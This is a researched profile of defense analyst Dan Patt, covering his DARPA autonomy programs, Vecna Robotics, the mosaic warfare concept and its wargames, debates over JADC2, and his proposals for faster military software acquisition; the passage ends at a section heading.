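# Dan Patt at the Hudson Institute: Autonomy, Software and the Design of US Military Forces

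## Dan Patt's career in robotics and defense research

Dan Patt is an aerospace engineer and defense analyst. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., where he writes about how the US military should organize its forces, change its software and bring robotic vehicles into service. He previously managed research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early, risky technology for the Pentagon, and then ran Vecna Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots.

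Patt has written with Bryan Clark, a former Navy submariner who directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology, and several other co-authors. They argue that a military gains more from recombining its forces and changing its software quickly than from owning the best individual weapons. Their argument is about force design, which is the choice of a military's units, weapons and command arrangements, and how they fit together. It is also about command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems commanders use to decide what forces do and to direct them.

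Much of Patt's writing concerns the kill chain, the sequence of sensor, decision-maker and weapon or jammer needed to act on a target. In one such chain, a drone spots a tank, an officer approves an attack and a rocket battery far behind the lines fires. If any link fails, so does the attack. The drone is an uncrewed system, a vehicle with no one aboard, whether a person operates it remotely or it runs on its own.

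### Joining DARPA

Patt holds a doctorate in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan. According to his DARPA staff biography, he developed uncrewed aircraft at Boeing, worked in the car industry, and then held a senior post at a small firm that specialized in autonomy and in quickly building prototypes of complete air vehicles. He joined DARPA in 2012 as a program manager in its Tactical Technology Office.

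A DARPA program manager takes up an idea, works out the business case, checks that the idea is feasible, picks the companies or laboratories that will do the work, and supervises them. The last task is to find someone, usually one of the armed services, to pay for the next stage, because DARPA pays for demonstrators, not fleets. A program can meet its technical goals and still come to nothing if no service wants to continue it.

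Patt's portfolio included four programs: Persistent Close Air Support, Tern, ALIAS and Gremlins. According to DARPA's biography, their common theme was using technology to make new "system architectures" possible. In other words, he was more interested in changing what an aircraft could connect to, and who or what had to operate it, than in improving a single aircraft.

### Persistent Close Air Support

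Close air support is the use of bombs and missiles from aircraft to help troops on the ground. A specially trained soldier or Marine, the joint terminal attack controller, tells the aircrew where the target is. When DARPA started Persistent Close Air Support (PCAS) in July 2010, two years before Patt arrived, controllers and pilots did this by voice, at best with a shared paper map, and could handle only one target at a time. The process could take up to an hour, according to DARPA's program page, *PCAS*. The agency wanted to cut that to six minutes.

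The controller marked the target on an Android tablet that showed a map and the positions of friendly forces. A digital link sent the target to equipment on the aircraft. In DARPA's design, software on the aircraft would recommend a route, a weapon and the best way to use it, and the controller and the aircrew would both have to authorize the strike. PCAS therefore automated the passing of information along the kill chain and much of the planning, while people still decided whether to fire.

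The full system had its first test on March 27, 2015, during a Marine Corps exercise. A controller on the ground marked a position near an uncrewed truck, and an MV-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, fired an inert missile at that position from 4.5 miles away. The missile hit it just over four minutes after the controller began, according to DARPA's *Marine Corps Leadership “Very Pleased” with 1st Successful Demonstration* (2015). The team had prepared the Osprey in under four months, whereas fitting an aircraft with a new weapon, mounting rail and targeting system typically takes at least a year. Patt concluded that it should become straightforward to add close air support to almost any aircraft.

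In another part of the exercise, a group of Marines in a simulated night battle had tablets but little idea where anyone else was. A second group arrived and launched a small drone that relayed data between their radios. Within seconds every tablet showed the position of all friendly forces.

From April to June 2015 the program moved on to the A-10, an Air Force attack aircraft, and flew 50 successful sorties in Nevada. Ten used live weapons, and all ten met the six-minute goal, according to DARPA's *PCAS Prototype Completes Successful Tests on A-10 Thunderbolt II Fighter* (2015). These are the agency's own figures. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, which DARPA put at half an hour or more in one account and at up to an hour in another. Neither report of the 2015 tests mentions an opponent trying to jam the data link, the condition that worries Patt and Clark most in their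 later work.

The tablet software was the part that lasted. DARPA had sent 500 tablets to units in Afghanistan by March 2013 (more than 750 systems, according to a later release), and troops there used them in place of paper maps. The A-10 tests ran on a version of the software called the Android Tactical Assault Kit, or ATAK. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with US Special Operations Command, so DARPA shares the credit. By September 2015, ATAK had reached thousands of users across the services. At that point, DARPA could report only the demonstrations and some continuing work with the Army for the equipment on the aircraft.

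### Tern

Destroyers and frigates have a helicopter deck but no runway, so they cannot launch the large, long-endurance drones that fly from airfields. Tern, a joint program with the Office of Naval Research, was meant to give these ships a drone of that kind. Northrop Grumman's design stood on its tail. It would lift off like a helicopter, tip forward to fly the mission like an airplane, then swing upright again to land. The flight control software was the difficult piece of automation because it had to manage the change between vertical and horizontal flight and land the aircraft on a small deck in rough seas.

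In November 2016 DARPA paid for a second test vehicle. Patt said it would make the flight demonstration more robust and let the military try out different payloads. The agency planned flights at sea for late 2018 (DARPA, 2016).

DARPA handed Tern over to the Office of Naval Research, and Graham Warwick reported in *Tern UAV Transitions To ONR, But No Flights?* that there no longer appeared to be firm plans to fly it. The Navy had $9.3 million for Tern in fiscal year 2019 and had planned to spend $14.4 million the next year. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) cut the planned $14.4 million to zero and stated that the service had terminated the program, but gave no technical or schedule reason. Northrop Grumman was under contract for three demonstrators at the time, according to Warwick's *DARPA/ONR To Develop VTOL Successor To ScanEagle*.

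That article was about a new attempt by the same two agencies, at a much smaller size. In June 2025, DARPA (2025) announced flight tests of five drones, each under 330 pounds, that take off and land vertically. Sikorsky, the helicopter maker, finished the first round of flights with its entry in July 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Nomad 100 Completes Initial Flight Test Phase for DARPA’s EVADE Program*.

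DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, has said that "some 70% of programs don't meet their metrics," Aerospace America reported. But Tern ended when its customer stopped paying, and it is not obviously a case of failed engineering.

### ALIAS

The Aircrew Labor In-cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) was meant to automate the routine work of flying types of aircraft the military already owns, so that the crew could focus on the mission or stay on the ground. Its core is MATRIX, an autonomy package from Sikorsky. Others continued the program after Patt, including Philip Root, whom DARPA's *Philip Root* lists as a former manager of ALIAS.

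This is the most active of the four programs today. On March 19, 2026, the Army received an experimental Black Hawk helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and it plans to test the aircraft on realistic supply missions in contested conditions, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). The helicopter's fly-by-wire controls carry commands as electrical signals, which allows the software to steer. DARPA (2026) treats the handover as the culmination of its work, and the technology now belongs to the Army's program office for utility helicopters.

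Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reported in April that two Black Hawks had flown side by side under full autonomy. In July Sikorsky agreed to put MATRIX into an uncrewed cargo aircraft from BETA Technologies, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft*. By October Sikorsky had included autonomy software in the package it is proposing to keep the Black Hawk in service past 2050, according to Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans*.

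Most of these reports originate with the manufacturer, whose claims do not quite agree. In April Lockheed Martin, which owns Sikorsky, wrote that the Army delivery "shows the tech is mature." A month earlier, in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026), a company vice president described the same helicopter as a tool to help the Army "mature and qualify" autonomy. The second description fits the facts better, because the Army has an experimental aircraft to test but has not yet put autonomous Black Hawks into ordinary units.

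### Gremlins

Under the Gremlins program, DARPA planned to launch groups of small drones from bombers, transports or fighters that stayed out of range of enemy air defenses. A larger aircraft would then catch the drones in the air and carry them home, where ground crews would ready them for reuse within 24 hours. The journalist Stew Magnuson explains in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* that DARPA expected each drone to last about 20 flights.

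The economic case depends on that number. A missile's whole cost goes into a single flight. A conventional aircraft spreads its cost over decades, but it must be built to last that long and maintained throughout. A drone that lasts 20 missions can have a cheap airframe and still bring its sensors back. This only works if another aircraft can catch the drone in flight, which requires the two to meet and connect in disturbed air. A C-130 transport first caught one in October 2021, years after Patt had left the agency.

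PCAS and ALIAS, whose main product was software, both passed something on to the services. They could use existing tablets, helicopters and attack aircraft, whereas Tern required the Navy to pay for a new aircraft. The contrast fits what Patt later argued, though four programs are far too few to establish a rule.

### The Strategic Technology Office and Vecna Robotics

In 2016 DARPA promoted Patt to deputy director of its Strategic Technology Office, which works mostly on what connects weapons: command and control, decision aids, communications, surveillance, and electronic warfare (such as jamming an enemy's radios and radars). He managed nearly $500 million a year in technology investments there, according to his speaker biography for the Robotics Summit. He and the office's director, Thomas Burns, coined the term "mosaic warfare". In 2017 he helped the deputy secretary of defense define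 a modernization initiative for the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

In January 2018 he left for industry to become chief executive of Vecna Robotics in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company made self-driving vehicles that moved boxes, carts, shelves and pallets around warehouses and factories. Software assigned the jobs, and each robot used its sensors to find its way. A team of people monitored the robots remotely and could take control if one got into trouble. The software was supposed to learn from these cases over time, a process Patt called "assisted machine learning" in an interview for Xconomy's *From DARPA to Vecna* (2018). The company said the same software could also direct other manufacturers' machines.

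Patt complained that the rest of the industry's products either forced customers to rebuild their premises or were brittle and did not work. Vecna let customers begin with a small installation and expand it as their workers came to trust the robots. He said the approach was already earning revenue but would not give figures, so there is little evidence to judge it by. He later applied lessons from warehouse robotics to the military's use of uncrewed systems.

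Dan Patt is more safely described as the first chief executive of Vecna Robotics than as its cofounder. Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt*, his current biography, says that he "cofounded" the company, as does DefenseScoop's *Dan Patt*, his author page at a defense news site. Accounts from 2018 do not support this in the ordinary sense of the word. The company's own announcement, which survives as RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Autonomy Lead Moves to New Post as CEO of Vecna Robotics*, says that Vecna appointed him and names Daniel Theobald as co-founder. By then the business had been selling robots since the spring of 2017. It had grown out of Vecna Technologies, a company about 20 years old that had split into three divisions the year before, and a spokeswoman told Xconomy that Patt was the robotics division's first chief executive. He may have helped turn the division into a standalone company, which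 is perhaps what the later biographies mean by "cofounded."

### Think tanks and business interests

Patt began publishing on military strategy while he was still in the robotics business. He was a non-resident senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank where Clark also worked. Hudson listed him as an adjunct fellow by August 2021, when he spoke at its event *Implementing Mosaic Warfare and Decision-Centric Operations* (2021), and later made him a senior fellow. He is also an adjunct fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, where he works on how the government allocates money for defense, according to FAS's *Dan Patt*.

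Patt also has two commercial roles. He supports strategy at STR, a national security technology company, and the automation and technology investment practice of Thomas H. Lee Partners, an investment firm. Hudson and DefenseScoop disclose both roles in their biographies of him. The roles matter because Patt advises the Pentagon to buy more software, decision aids and autonomous systems, and companies that sell or invest in such technology stand to gain if it does. Neither biography names the products or investments he works on, so readers can't match a particular recommendation to a particular interest from these disclosures alone.

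The research itself raises a similar question. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) acknowledges DARPA as its sponsor, so the agency paid for an assessment of its own concept, and one of the assessors had helped to create that concept. This does not make the argument wrong, but its credibility has to depend more on the wargames and simulations than on the authors' standing.

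## Mosaic forces and machine-assisted command

In April 2019, Clark, Patt and the operations researcher Harrison Schramm published an early version of their theory in OTH Journal as "Decision Maneuver: the Next Revolution in Military Affairs". Their 2020 study for DARPA, *Mosaic Warfare*, turned the theory into a design for a force and a way of commanding it. They then compared that force with a conventional American one in three wargames.

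According to the theory of decision-centric warfare, a military can win by making faster and better decisions than its enemy, and by making the enemy's decisions harder, without having to destroy most of the enemy's forces. Clark and colleagues contrast this approach with attrition and with network-centric warfare.

In the authors' view, the US military is still designed for attrition, which means destroying enemy forces until they can no longer fight. It relies on ships, aircraft and formations that each do many jobs. These are expensive, so there are few of them, and they travel in large groups for mutual protection. China and Russia now have the long-range sensors and precision weapons to find and hit these groups.

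Network-centric warfare, an idea from the late 1990s, was meant to improve decisions by centralizing them. A senior commander would see the whole theater of war and be able to talk to every unit in it. The authors doubt this can work against an enemy that can jam radio links and disrupt sensors over wide areas.

Decision-centric warfare assumes that many links will fail. US forces would present the enemy with several dilemmas at once, too quickly for it to regroup, so that guarding against one attack would leave it more exposed to another. The authors borrow from the military theorist John Boyd, who divided decisions into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Satellites and commercial sensors make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing, so the authors target orientation, the step in which the enemy works out what the forces it can see are about to do.

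They cite the Second World War, arguing that Allied bombers and convoys got through largely because jamming and deception kept German fighters and submarines from finding them in time. They call this "virtual attrition". That reading is open to dispute, since Germany also lost hundreds of submarines.

### Disaggregation

A few large ships can't present an enemy with many dilemmas. The authors propose disaggregation, which means splitting the functions of one multi-mission platform among several simpler and cheaper units. In their example, a frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels replace a group of three destroyers. Each destroyer carries its own sensors, command equipment and weapons. In the new group, commanders might sail in the frigate while one uncrewed vessel carries a radar, another a jammer and another missiles.

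In mosaic warfare, the DARPA concept that Patt helped name, a force consists of many such units that commanders can quickly combine and recombine. A small drone could serve as a sensor, a decoy or a radio relay, and switch roles during an operation. If an enemy had built up ballistic missiles to keep aircraft carriers at a distance, the commander could instead strike with drones and with missiles from submarines and uncrewed vessels.

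Simpler units should also be easier to update. The F-22 fighter took about 30 years to develop, and in that time the Soviet and then Russian militaries fielded six generations of the air defenses it was meant to beat. The authors blame the slow pace on the tight integration of American aircraft and ships, in which one new component can force changes to many others.

They do not propose to scrap the existing fleet. To equip their wargame force, they assumed that the Pentagon would redirect 10 percent of its procurement budget from 2019 to 2035. They spent only about $100 billion of that money, to allow for support equipment and for programs that the Pentagon could not easily end early.

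Small units also have drawbacks. They carry less fuel, have no crew to repair them, and often need a larger ship or aircraft to bring them to the fight. The authors consider them a poor fit for counterinsurgency, disaster relief and training. They could also weaken deterrence. Allies are used to seeing a carrier group arrive, and might take a scattered and confusing force for a lack of resolve. An enemy might take it for weakness or the start of an attack, and strike first.

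### From task to plan

A commander with a small staff could not keep track of so many units and combinations. Patt and his co-authors therefore propose "human command and machine control". Its main component is a machine-enabled control system, software that turns a commander's task orders into proposed force packages and tactics.

Suppose a commander wants to blind a coastal radar before dawn. The commander enters the task, its location, time and priority, the acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software identifies the units the commander can communicate with, and the commander chooses which to make available.

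The software then requests bids from those units. Each bid contains data about what the unit could contribute, including its distance, speed, condition and chance of success. A jamming drone 20 miles from the radar would normally make a better bid than one 200 miles away. The software takes the tasks in order of priority and assembles the best bids into complete kill chains.

The software presents a course of action (COA), a proposed plan that names the units, tactics and movements for a set of tasks. The commander checks the plan against the wider strategy and approves or rejects it. A commander who dislikes every plan changes the task orders and runs the software again. After approval, human staff send out the orders, although the authors expect the software to take over that job later. Units that lose contact continue with the task, using their own sensors and predictions of what the other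 units are doing.

The authors compare the bidding to Uber's matching of drivers and riders, and the Hudson Institute used the same comparison to introduce their next report. The comparison explains the mechanism well but makes the problem look easier than it is, because Uber has an enormous number of past trips to learn from and no enemy trying to destroy its cars.

Reviewing a plan also takes time, during which units may move, lose contact or be destroyed. Each rerun loses some of the speed that the system is supposed to provide, but the authors expect the delay to be much shorter than in conventional planning.

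#### Why command follows communications

In the mosaic proposal, a commander controls the units that he or she can reach, whereas militaries usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to match. If jamming cuts a large force into pieces, software divides it into cells, each with its own commander, and tries to keep related tasks within one cell. The software leaves out units that are too hard to reach or that the tasks don't require.

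Machine-assisted command builds on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. American forces treat mission command as a fallback for when they lose contact with headquarters. In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt argue that it should be the normal way of working, because the officer on the spot has fresher information and an enemy will find it harder to predict the decisions of many different junior leaders. But a junior officer without a planning staff may fall back on textbook tactics, which an enemy will know. The software is supposed to make up for the missing staff. Clark and Patt suggest that it start from "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations, since working out every plan from scratch would take too long.

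#### What the AI does

The AI in this scheme is narrow: it does a particular job within limits that people set. Its main job is to predict whether a plan will work. A detailed physics simulation might take minutes when the commander has only seconds, so a machine-learning model would estimate the result from past operations. Individual drones might also use AI to recognize targets or avoid threats.

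Neural networks need many examples that closely resemble the real situation, but there are few recordings of jamming against modern air-defense radars. For such cases, the authors suggest statistical methods that can learn from less data. They also acknowledge that people can't easily trace a machine-learning model's prediction back to its inputs, so the software would have to explain its plans.

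Humans still set the strategy, choose the tasks and approve the plans. The authors do not propose a system that sets its own tasks, writes its own orders and approves its own plans, which they class as general AI. But they expect commanders to scrutinize the software's proposals closely at first and accept them more readily as it builds a track record.

### The wargames

The three games were set around 2035. In one, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an armed overthrow. In another, a regional power attacked its neighbors, and the game included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. The third game was the hardest and required US forces to weaken a great power's network of radars, air defenses and missiles in Kenya and Tanzania during a larger conflict across the Indian Ocean.

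Two American sides played each scenario separately, with forces of roughly equal total capability. The Traditional side had the force the Pentagon was already planning and made its plans by hand. The Mosaic side had a command group and three planning cells, which used a simplified version of the control software. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting, and a computer model calculated the results. The enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust.

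Clark and colleagues wanted to test five hypotheses: that commanders would trust the software, that Mosaic forces would be more complex and so degrade enemy decisions, that Mosaic forces would take more actions at once, that they would decide faster, and that their commanders would be better able to carry out a strategy.

#### Trust

Players quickly accepted the software and most of its plans, including some with unfamiliar mixtures of units. This is weak evidence of trust, because the rules did not let players write their own plans. They could only accept a plan or change the task and try again. The software had no real simulation behind it and used very simple descriptions of the units. The authors concede that players tended to accept its proposals "without significant question or analysis."

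Players also relied on a single number that rated each plan, although it was not a true measure of the force's capability. Some wanted to know which communications a plan depended on, how the units would move, and why each unit was included, but the game software could not explain these in detail.

#### Complexity

The authors gave each group of units a complexity score, which is the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains it could form. If every sensor can work with every command node and every weapon, the calculation is:

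score = ln(sensors × command nodes × weapons)

A hypothetical force with 2 sensors, 1 command node and 2 weapons can form 4 chains and scores 1.4. A second hypothetical force, with 10 sensors, 3 command nodes and 10 weapons, can form 300 chains and scores 5.7. The larger force has 75 times as many chains but only about four times the score, because the score is logarithmic.

In the third game, at least three-quarters of the Mosaic groups scored higher than three-quarters of the Traditional ones. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a force with more separate parts that can all work together has more combinations. The score also counts ten identical drones as ten different sensors, although one good jammer might defeat them all. Above all, the games did not test whether complexity made the enemy's decisions worse, because there was no live enemy. The authors recommend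 including one in future games.

#### Number of actions and speed

The Mosaic side carried out more actions at once in the second and third games. It also had more planners, which may account for part of the difference. The gap narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the Traditional side left more of the detail to subordinate units. An ordinary force may therefore be able to gain some of the Mosaic advantage by delegating more. The gap did not stay narrow, because the Traditional side had to plan more carefully as it lost ships and aircraft. Its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

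Mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently than Traditional teams. Mosaic players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that they only had to adjust, while Traditional players built every plan from scratch. The authors accept that a modeling tool might have sped up the Traditional side too. No team combined a traditional force with the new software, or a Mosaic force with hand planning, so the games can't separate the effect of the units from that of the software.

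#### Carrying out a strategy

Both sides began the third game with attacks across the whole region. The Mosaic side spread its forces thinly and accepted losses, concentrated on the main missile sites, then spread out again to stop the enemy from recovering. It reached its objective after two of the three phases. The Traditional side lost ships and aircraft it could not spare, began attacking targets one after another, and was still trying to weaken the missile launchers when the game ended.

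The Mosaic side lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third of what the Traditional side lost. This result supports the claim that cheap units let a commander take risks. It gives less support to the theory that confusion wins wars, because the Mosaic side succeeded largely by destroying radars and missiles.

The result also depends on technology that did not exist. The authors assumed that communications between units, AI control and autonomous vehicles would work well enough, and that translation software would let different systems exchange data, though the games included some jamming. They also assumed adequate supplies, in scenarios that lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles. Those conditions are generous for a concept aimed mainly at a war with China, which American forces would fight far from home.

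The study concluded that the games "suggested" that Mosaic forces might mount more simultaneous actions, but later summaries were less careful. In 2021 slides, Walton, a co-author of the later Hudson work, wrote that the games had "revealed" that having more options improves the pace of operations.

### The case against a universal network

At Hudson, Clark and Patt turned from designing an ideal force to what commanders could do with the one they have. *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021) proposes that commanders combine units for a specific problem shortly before using them. In one scenario from the report, as summarized by Hudson, repeatedly recombining units changes an enemy's calculations without any new weapon. On this account, the main obstacle is the Pentagon's practice of setting requirements and budgets years ahead and buying large numbers of identical systems.

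A companion report with Walton, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, aims for an "optionality advantage". Clark explains the term in *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*: a commander with more options is more likely to find a good one quickly, and the enemy has to prepare for all of them.

In that article he criticized Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services. CSBA describes the goal as linking every system in one network, all the time. Clark considered this a repeat of network-centric warfare.

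*One-Size-Fits-None* (2022) develops the criticism. *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities* (Clark and Patt, 2022) gives three reasons why the top-down plan would fail. Synchronizing the military's hundreds of networks is a vast job. Universal standards suit a simple system such as the landline telephone but are too rigid for war. Units from different services usually meet for the first time in the theater, so they have not practiced together.

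Clark and Patt wanted regional commanders to name their most urgent problems and the Pentagon to build kill chains for those first. Hudson Institute's *Russia and China Have the 'Home-Team' Advantage* (2022) recommended extending a pilot program of this kind from the Pacific to Europe. It cited Ukraine, where soldiers had assembled networks from drones, cell phones and Starlink terminals without waiting for a central plan.

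Others thought the Pentagon had too little standardization, and CNAS's *For JADC2 to Have a Chance, DoD Needs to Get Serious* (2021) called for serious work on data standards. The two positions overlap more than they appear to. In a later paper, *Integrated by Mission*, Clark, Patt and Seraphin argued for tools that let systems with different data formats exchange information on demand, and for setting up connections one mission at a time.

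The Pentagon has since moved some way toward them. Clark and Patt wrote in *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2* that the program was progressing because it had reversed its original approach. (The added C stands for "Combined" and means that allies are included.) Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, software already in use, the effective backbone of CJADC2. The services, however, are still building their own systems on top of it or beside it. Some Army units told Bondar and Mande that they struggle with ill-fitting versions of ATAK, the tablet software from Patt's close air support program.

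#### A hedge

Clark and Patt argue that even a working network would not be enough, because China can produce targets faster and more cheaply than the United States can produce effective shots at them. In DefenseScoop, they called for a "hedge force" for Taiwan, a specialized group of short-range uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines that would act as a mobile minefield in narrow zones along the coast. It would damage and delay Chinese transports, making them easier targets for long-range missiles, and force their escorts to reveal themselves by switching on their defenses. Clark and Patt (2024) suggested similar forces against Russian submarines off the US East Coast and drone attacks in the Middle East.

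They wrote that the vehicles could operate without human intervention "beyond programming their rules of engagement." This is looser control than in the 2020 study, where a commander approved each plan. The hedge force would also work largely by sinking and damaging ships, which is closer to attrition than the original theory was.

### Critics and replies

In Modern War Institute's *A Bad Romance*, Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, criticizes US operational concepts in general for relying on dilemmas. He argues that an enemy has its own plans to disrupt command and set the pace, and that Russia treats psychological effects as an aid to physical destruction. Marine Corps Association's *Updating Defeat Mechanisms* cites a similar finding by the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady, who expects paralysis to be much harder to impose in future conventional wars. An article in War on the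 Rocks attributes part of Ukraine's failure in 2023, when its forces attacked deep Russian defenses that had no open flank, to an American bias toward maneuver.

Clark replies that maneuver "still employs attrition" but relies more on better decisions. He also expects China to make its gains through pressure below the level of open war, where there may be little to shoot at. A paper from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, defends mosaic warfare similarly, arguing that it uses attrition to create dilemmas but works mainly by denying, delaying or disrupting what the enemy is trying to do. The Japanese version concedes that if a conflict does turn into a war of attrition, the firepower and survivability of individual units may matter as much as decisions. A long war would then favor some of the qualities that disaggregation gives up.

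Hideyuki Takahashi (2020) makes a more basic criticism in *軍事的意思決定概念の新旧比較分析* (a comparison of old and new concepts of military decision-making). He finds that published accounts of mosaic warfare do not explain consistently what is new about it. Clark and colleagues do offer one distinction, that network-centric warfare was meant to improve only American decisions, while their own concept is also meant to disrupt the enemy's. Their wargames did not test whether it would disrupt enemy decisions.

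In *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which cites the 2020 study, Kate Devitt argues that if machines speed up decisions beyond what people can follow, commanders will lose track of events and lack the knowledge they need to be morally responsible. She calls for extensive simulation and training before a war, so that commanders know the range of decisions the system may make. The 2020 study offers a partial answer, since commanders have to review every plan, which limits how much they can take on, and the software is supposed to explain its proposals. But the players were ready to accept what the software proposed, in a game where no lives were at stake, which gives Devitt's worry some support.

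Delegating to machines also complicates the idea of mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) examines which principles of mission command a machine can meet. For several, the answer is "Yes and No," depending on the machine's role and relation to the people involved.

Bondar and Mande apply the issue to weapons policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People usually apply this definition to drones and missiles. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and CSIS published Bondar and Mande's argument that the definition should also cover command software that selects targets and directs weapons against them. They also want the US military to build such software and experiment with it soon.

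Under their definition, the 2020 study's control system would fall into the category once it could choose targets and order strikes without a commander approving each attack. The software could still issue orders, as the study planned, without falling into the category if a human approved them first. A formal test of this kind can't distinguish between a commander who examines a plan before approving it and one who approves it without examining it.

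## Software that can change during a war

In the 2020 study, Patt and his co-authors assumed that different systems could exchange data. In his later work, he asks how a military would build software that allows this and keep it useful once an enemy began to adapt. His main co-author on the subject is Jason Weiss, a Navy veteran and former chief software officer of the Defense Department.

### Fluid and frozen software

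Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. A tool called a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular kind of processor, which are what a ship or aircraft carries. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Patt (2024) compares software under development to wet clay. While engineers have the source code, the tools to build it and reports from users, they can quickly fix a fault or add a feature. Once they compile and install the software, it becomes "brittle and frozen." A squadron that finds a fault can't repair it, because the source code and tools are somewhere else.

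Patt's example is the F-35 fighter, which runs on about eight million lines of code. Its developers mostly use a "waterfall" process, in which they plan, build and test a large package of changes, then deliver it, often years later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022), an article about Weiss and Patt's work, describes how enemy radars might switch to a wartime mode that the fighter's software doesn't recognize, leaving pilots exposed until a new version arrives.

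However, software only partly explains the F-35's delays. The Block 4 upgrade needs more computing power, and in a footnote Patt attributes its delay to problems with hardware and testing as well as code.

Starlink is a clearer example. When Russia jammed the satellite network in Ukraine, SpaceX got around the interference within hours by changing its software, according to Weiss. SpaceX builds the satellites, writes the code and runs the network, so it could fix the problem itself.

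### How firm are the Ukraine figures?

Patt told Congress that Excalibur shells, fired from US-made howitzers and guided partly by GPS, hit their targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, he wrote, Russian jamming had cut the rate to 6 percent. He also wrote that a radio lasted about three months before its users had to reprogram or replace it. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, but named no publication.

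Other sources support the fall in accuracy, but not the claim that it took six weeks. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, give the same two percentages but date the lower one to August 2023, during Ukraine's offensive. Patt himself told the hearing that the drop took "a matter of a few months" (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*, 2024). Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post describe a fall from over 50 percent in early 2023 to under 10 percent over several months. They also note that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many impacts were not observed, so the 6 percent figure may be too precise.

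The radio figure is less reliable, because Patt gave it as three months in his written testimony and as three weeks when he spoke the same day.

Excalibur also shows less about software than Patt suggests. GPS signals are so weak that a stronger transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. New code may help a shell reject a false signal, but a shell facing heavy jamming may need another way to navigate.

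Patt also wrote that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50 percent "efficiency," while those that depended on companies struggled to reach 20 percent. He didn't define efficiency, and the first group may also have had better pilots or more money.

#### Munitions that can be updated

In 2024 Patt and Clark worked with Nadia Schadlow, a Hudson colleague and former deputy national security advisor, on munitions that the United States could both mass-produce and update. Without updates, a single countermeasure can make a whole stockpile less useful, but factories work best when a design stays the same. If most of the changes are in software, a factory can keep making the same weapon.

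The Ukrainian assessments show how such a contest can go. Ukraine began using JDAMs, bombs that steer by GPS, in February 2023, and within weeks jamming made them less accurate. American manufacturers supplied improved guidance in May, which helped until Russia stepped up its jamming. Hit rates reached a low in July, but were above 60 percent for much of the year. A different weapon, the GBU-39 small-diameter bomb, hit almost 90 percent of the time, which the assessments link to its small surface area, so a weapon's physical design can matter as much as how quickly engineers can change its code.

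### Six principles for buying software

*Software Defines Tactics*, a Hudson report by Weiss and Patt from December 2022, is a handbook for the officials who run weapons programs. Weiss and Patt (2023) summarized its six principles in an article with the same title. They don't want one standard method for the whole Pentagon. By their count, the choices of programming language, contract, staffing and so on can be combined in more than six billion ways.

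Weiss and Patt's first principle is to use a software factory, a set of tools and procedures that turns source code into working software and can rebuild it whenever the code changes. A program manager would first look for an existing factory to adapt, since the Pentagon already had at least 30. They want the government to own the factories and contractors to run them, so that a factory can survive quiet years and its staff can grow quickly in a war.

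The record of these factories is mixed. Kroger, who co-founded the Air Force's Kessel Run and now runs a company in the same business, writes in *Rapid software delivery is possible inside DoW* that Kessel Run took five applications from concept to use in an average of 124 days. But he writes that this success "didn't scale," because leaders left and money went into custom platforms when better commercial ones existed.

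The second principle concerns security approval, which normally applies to a finished version of a program. Under a continuous authorization to operate, an official approves the way a team builds, checks and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions that pass the checks without another review. Weiss and Patt advise managers to involve that official from the start.

Third, the government should own a program's interfaces, even more than its source code. An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. A manager who controls the APIs can replace one supplier's component without rebuilding everything that connects to it.

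The fourth principle is to recruit as a software company would. Kessel Run advertised on social media and presented itself as an exclusive club, and some people took a pay cut to join.

Fifth, programs should buy services whose quality they can measure, and save their own developers for problems that no supplier has solved. A supplier might guarantee that a system will work 99.9 percent of the time and accept a penalty if it doesn't. That still allows almost nine hours of failure a year, which would matter a great deal if they all came during an attack.

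Under the sixth principle, zero-trust design, developers assume that intruders will get in. They divide the software into parts they can defend separately, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest. The software might also feed an intruder false data while it alerts the security team.

#### Interfaces and recombination

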